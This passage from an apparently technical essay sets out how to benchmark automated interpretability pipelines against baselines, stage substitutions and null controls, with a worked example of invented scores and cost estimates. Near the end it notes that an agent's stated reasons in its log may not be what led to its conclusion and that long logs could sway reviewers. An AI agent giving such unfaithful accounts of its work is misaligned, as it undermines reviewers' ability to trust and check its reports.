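Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On the year-completion task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of seven settings produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. One of those circuits had 10 edges and another had 28, but the published overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only three edges. So two pipelines could have the same faithfulness score but give a language model almost entirely different components to explain.

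Some of the instability probably comes from circuits that never matched the full model well. On the indirect object task in the same model, every setting produced a circuit that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Stability alone isn't a gain, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary edges would have a perfect overlap of 1. To test a gain in faithfulness, researchers can run the pipeline and the baseline on each resampled set of prompts, score both circuits on the same separate test prompts, and subtract the baseline's score from the pipeline's. The spread of those differences shows whether the pipeline would still lead with a different choice of prompts.

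## A set of baselines for a pipeline that both localizes and explains

A pipeline might have three stages: a search agent finds the circuit behind a behavior, an explaining agent describes each component, and the explaining agent then tests its descriptions and revises the ones that fail. Comparing this pipeline with a single simple system measures only the combined gain from all three stages, so finding out where the gain came from takes more runs.

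Networks with known circuits are best for these runs because researchers can check both the list of components and the descriptions. The 84 InterpBench models that Khan and colleagues annotated would work. A suitable score is the percentage of the true components that the pipeline both finds and describes correctly.

### Replacing one stage at a time

In stage substitution, researchers replace one stage with a simpler method and leave the others unchanged. Gradient attribution replaces the search agent, using the same prompts and returning a circuit of the same size. A one-pass system replaces the explaining agent. To replace the testing stage, the pipeline keeps its first description.

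The usual matching rules apply, and using the same language model in every run is especially important. Among the agents that Tan and colleagues tested on finding SAE features, scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of model capability.

The information passed between stages can affect the score as much as the stages themselves. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports that pipelines built from several language model calls lose up to 40 points of accuracy when each stage receives only the previous stage's output. It locates the loss by giving the original problem to one stage at a time and measuring the improvement. A search agent may pass on notes about each component, while gradient attribution passes on only a list of components and their scores. If the explainer does better with the search agent's circuit, the notes could be the reason. Passing on only the list in every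 run removes this difference, and one extra run with the notes shows how much they help.

Deleting a stage is a cruder test than replacing it. Khan and colleagues deleted HyVE's observation and testing stages one at a time. Deleting observation lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 18 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 10 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This was a larger loss than deleting testing caused with Claude, but a smaller one with Gemini, so a stage's contribution depends on the language model that runs it. Adding the two losses would be a mistake, because an agent with no observation stage can still learn about a component while testing it.

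### A worked example

The scores in this table are invented. The explaining agent includes the testing stage.

| | One-pass explainer | Explaining agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 60 | 68 |
| Search agent | 62 | 71 |

The search agent adds 2 points when the explainer is simple (62 − 60) and 3 when it is an agent (71 − 68). The explaining agent adds 8 points with the simple circuit (68 − 60) and 9 with the search agent's circuit (71 − 62). The interaction is the part of the gain that appears only when both agents are present:

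71 − 68 − 62 + 60 = 1.

Replacing the search agent in the full pipeline loses 3 points, and replacing the explaining agent loses 9. These losses add up to 12, more than the whole gain of 11, because the sum counts the interaction between the two stages twice. Averaging each agent's contribution with and without the other agent avoids this and gives 2.5 points for the search agent and 8.5 for the explaining agent.

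Reporting only "71 against 60" would leave out nearly all of this. Readers could reasonably conclude that the pipeline is much better at finding circuits, even though gradient attribution with the same explaining agent scores 68. Someone who needed only a circuit finder would gain very little from the search agent.

The interaction is also the hardest of these numbers to measure precisely. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 1 point, a stage's average contribution also has a standard error of 1 point, but the interaction has a standard error of 2 points. An interaction of 1 point would be indistinguishable from zero.

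Even a reliable interaction wouldn't prove that the agents help each other. Suppose gradient attribution finds 80% of the true components and the search agent finds 83%. The one-pass explainer correctly describes 75% of the components it receives, and the explaining agent describes 85%. Multiplying each localization rate by each explanation rate gives 60, 62.25, 68 and 70.55, which round to the scores in the table. The exact interaction is 0.3 points, which rounding increases to 1, and it arises only because the better explainer correctly describes more of the extra components that the search agent finds.

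### Giving the explainer the true circuit

Another run skips localization and gives the explainer the true circuit. In the example, the one-pass explainer would score 75 and the explaining agent 85. The full pipeline scores 71, so localization errors lower its score by 14 points. The search agent added 3 points to the 68 that gradient attribution achieved, while a perfect localizer would have added 17.

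A user with a new network has no true circuit to supply, so a score of 85 is not the pipeline's end-to-end accuracy. Haklay et al. and Khan et al. both start from known circuits, and Khan et al. state that their results measure explanation rather than discovery.

The list of components is also evidence, because it implies that every component on it matters and that nothing else does. The explainer can therefore infer one component's role from what the others leave undone. If the list has errors, the explainer may look for a role that doesn't exist, or attribute a missing component's role to one on the list.

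Multiplying the given-circuit score by the share of components found therefore only estimates end-to-end accuracy, and researchers still have to run the whole pipeline to measure it. The estimate could be too low if localizers mostly miss components with weak or redundant effects, which are probably also harder to describe. It could be too high if errors in the list make the explainer less accurate.

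### How localization errors limit the score

Suppose the test networks contain 100 true components. Gradient attribution returns 100 components, of which 80 are correct, so even a perfect explainer could score at most 80. The explaining agent correctly describes 68 of those 80. A perfect explainer would therefore add 12 points, while a perfect localizer would add 17 if the agent still described 85% of the components correctly.

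A localizer can raise this limit by returning more components. If it returned 200 and found 95 of the true ones, the explaining agent would correctly describe about 81 of them. The score would rise from 68 to 81, but a reader would have to pick out those 81 descriptions from a list of 200. The F1 score penalizes the extra components:

F1 = 2 × correct descriptions / (true components + reported components).

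F1 falls from 2 × 68 / 200 = 68% to 2 × 81 / 300 = 54%. Researchers should either fix the circuit size or report F1.

An explainer can repair some of these errors by recognizing components that don't matter. When Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, they deliberately kept four components that had little causal effect on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 generally recognized them as redundant. With an explainer like this, a more precise localizer adds less, so the interaction between the two could even be negative.

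Researchers can sometimes trace errors to a stage of the pipeline without extra runs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe and group the features in attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The prompts asked for facts such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the researchers looked for a group representing the unstated middle step, in this case Texas. The pipeline found the middle step for 97 of 100 prompts. In two of the failures, the graph contained suitable features but GPT-5 mini hadn't grouped them, and in the third the graph had no such features. Better grouping could therefore have raised the score to 99, while better localization alone could have raised it to at most 98.

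### Which baseline tests which claim

Researchers need only the comparisons that match their claims about a pipeline. For each claim, the table lists as the baseline the simplest method whose success would refute it.

| Claim | Smallest baseline that could refute it | Null control |
|---|---|---|
| It finds the right parts | Gradient attribution with the same prompts and circuit size | Random circuits with the same number of components in each layer |
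| It describes them correctly | The most common role for each type of component, or a word list for a feature | The pipeline's own descriptions, shuffled among components of the same type |
| It needs autonomy | A one-pass system with the same language model and tools | The same agent, with random experiments in place of the ones it requests |
| It needs internal access | The same language model with only the network's inputs and outputs | The same tools, returning activations from unrelated prompts |
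| It discovers something unnamed | A language model that reads the same texts and lists what stands out | The same pipeline on a network with random weights, counting its "discoveries" |

The random circuits need the same number of components in each layer as the circuit being tested, because changing any large set of components can disrupt a model. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested groups of labeled features by suppressing those for one answer and amplifying those for another. In three of their four sets of questions, the same number of random features in each layer suppressed the original answer more than the labeled features did, so a test of suppression alone would have favored the random features. But the random features almost never produced the intended new answer. On questions about US states, they did so in 0.7%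 of cases, compared with 72.8% for the labeled features.

Null controls can also score above the theoretical chance level. Patel and colleagues asked a language model to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to a group. Guessing would score 10%, but the model scored 22% on randomly formed groups.

A pipeline can beat both the baseline and the null control without producing useful descriptions. When Patel and colleagues applied their pipeline to addition problems, its groups scored 87% on the same test. Yet only 12 of 1,885 group names described an arithmetic mechanism, while most described surface tokens such as a digit or a plus sign. The test showed that each group's features belonged together, but not that the groups explained how the model adds. Claiming that descriptions are correct therefore requires a score based on known roles or on predictions about new interventions.

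A baseline that tests whether internal access helps should see only the network's inputs and outputs, and should be able to query the network as often as the pipeline does. Barez and colleagues consider it an open challenge to develop internal tools that give interpretability agents a clear advantage.

### What published systems have compared

As of December 2026, no published system appears to have run this full set. Several have run parts of it.

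Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, built a pipeline that finds important neurons with RelP, groups them and describes each group. They compared their grouping method with standard ones such as k-means. They also had an expert and a language model describe the same eight hand-made groups, which is a version of the given-circuit run. The language model did about as well as the expert at describing what activates a group (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better at describing the group's effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). However, the language model's result was the best of 20 descriptions, selected with the same score. They ran the whole pipeline too and checked its groups by intervening on them, but they did not test combinations of simple and elaborate stages.

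InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, also has separate baselines for finding and explaining features. Its method for grouping prompts by language matched the true languages better than k-means, scoring 0.32 against 0.12, where 0 is random grouping and 1 is perfect agreement. The baseline for explanations was a one-shot description. These comparisons can't show whether the agent's descriptions are still better when a simple method picks the features.

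Patel and colleagues came close to a stage substitution when they applied the same describing and grouping steps to neurons instead of transcoder features. The pipeline grouped 60% of the transcoder features but only 22% of the neurons. But the neuron graphs were more than three times as large, so they probably contained more unimportant units. The number of units grouped per graph was similar, at 27 features and 32 neurons.

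*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and verifies the results. The researchers compared the whole system with Claude Code and another AI research system, including on reproducing 16 papers. They also removed its database of 13,000 interpretability studies, but measured the effect on the diversity of its hypotheses, not their accuracy. In one case study, the system found important attention heads with a ranking based on Fisher information, which is computed from squared gradients. This ranking is already a simple localization method, so any advantage in that case would have to come from how the system chose the question and the experiments.

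*HalluSAE* (2026), which detects false statements by language models, is the closest match to the two-by-two example. One stage selects layers and the other selects SAE features, with random features as the control. On unfamiliar data, most of the gain came from selecting features, which raised the AUC by 15.0 points, compared with 1.1 for selecting layers and 17.4 for doing both.

The study reports a significant interaction, but its statistics are inconsistent. Four conditions with five measurements each give 20 data points, which can't support a test with 356 degrees of freedom. The number of features also changed between conditions, from 130 with layer selection alone to 420 with feature selection alone. HalluSAE is a detector, so its score doesn't measure the quality of written explanations.

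### What the full set costs

Running HyVE once on all 84 InterpBench circuits cost Khan and colleagues $34 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $148 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures allow a rough cost estimate for the example pipeline, which makes every claim in the table except discovery.

The full set includes seven versions that use an agent:

- the explaining agent with the simple, search-agent and true circuits
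- the full pipeline without testing
- the null controls with random experiments and unrelated activations
- an agent that sees only inputs and outputs

Running each version three times takes 21 agent runs. Three searches for circuits add the equivalent of three more, if a search costs about as much as an explanation. The one-pass explainer also needs nine runs, three on each of the three circuits. If each costs a tenth as much as an agent run, the nine together cost about as much as one agent run. This is a cautious estimate, because InterpAgent's loop cost 34 times as much as a single description. The total is about 25 agent runs, or between $840 and $3,700. Random circuits and shuffled descriptions need only scoring.

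This leaves out grading, programming and computing time. Larger models can also make localization slow. Birardi and Paulo needed 14 to 24 minutes on one GPU to build and group a single graph for a model with 2 billion parameters, so 100 graphs would take 23 to 40 hours.

Researchers with a small budget can keep only the four runs in the two-by-two table, the one-pass explainer with the true circuit, and a single call per task in which a language model sees only example inputs and outputs. With one repetition, this takes one search, two runs of the explaining agent and four cheap runs, for about $115 to $500. Running all 84 circuits once is better than running a third of them three times, because repeating a task is no substitute for testing a new one. Researchers can start with the cheap runs. If the language model can identify most of the roles from the examples alone, the benchmark is too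 easy to show a need for internal access, and they should change it before paying for the agents.

### Pipelines that are no more accurate

A pipeline may be worth having even if it is no more accurate than its baselines, because it could be cheaper, work at a larger scale or leave records that people can check. These are reasonable goals, but whether a pipeline meets them should also be tested against baselines.

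Patel and colleagues put the cost of their pipeline at $0.05 to $0.60 per graph, compared with one or two hours of a researcher's time. Their pipeline is a simple method in which a language model reads feature descriptions and groups them, without running experiments. Since this simple method already provides large savings over human labor, the same savings aren't a reason to prefer a more elaborate pipeline.

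InterpAgent's comparison with human work has the same problem. Its developers report that its statistical ranking took less than two minutes to find neurons that researchers had taken about a day to identify. However, a short program could run that ranking without an agent.

Automated annotation makes it possible to search more graphs than a researcher would annotate by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and examined ten by hand, of which two were interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features related to rivers were active although the prompt never mentioned water. A comparison with ten random graphs would show whether the ratings helped. A language model given only the prompt and the answer might also have guessed the connection to rivers, since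 "North Fork" is a common river name.

The best argument for a pipeline that doesn't improve accuracy is that its records can be checked. Suppose two systems each describe 70 of 100 components correctly. One gives no indication of which descriptions to trust, while the other marks 60 that passed a test, 57 of which are correct. Someone who relies only on the marked descriptions will be wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%. The baseline for this claim is a one-pass system that reports its confidence in each description. If the 60 descriptions with the highest confidence are just as reliable, the tests are no better than confidence scores at identifying which descriptions to trust.

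Birardi and Paulo's pipeline is easier to check than an agent's log because it assigns features to groups with fixed rules. A researcher can see which threshold determined each assignment and change it. An agent's log shows which experiments the agent ran and what they returned, but the agent's stated reasons may not be what led to its conclusion. Khan and colleagues argue that even a correct description must pass a causal test before anyone accepts it as a mechanism, and that failed experiments should stay visible to human reviewers.

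Researchers can measure whether such records help by giving reviewers a mixture of right and wrong descriptions, showing the full log to half of the reviewers, and counting how many errors each group catches in an hour. A long log could slow reviewers without making them more accurate. It could also persuade them to accept a wrong description because so much work appears to support it.
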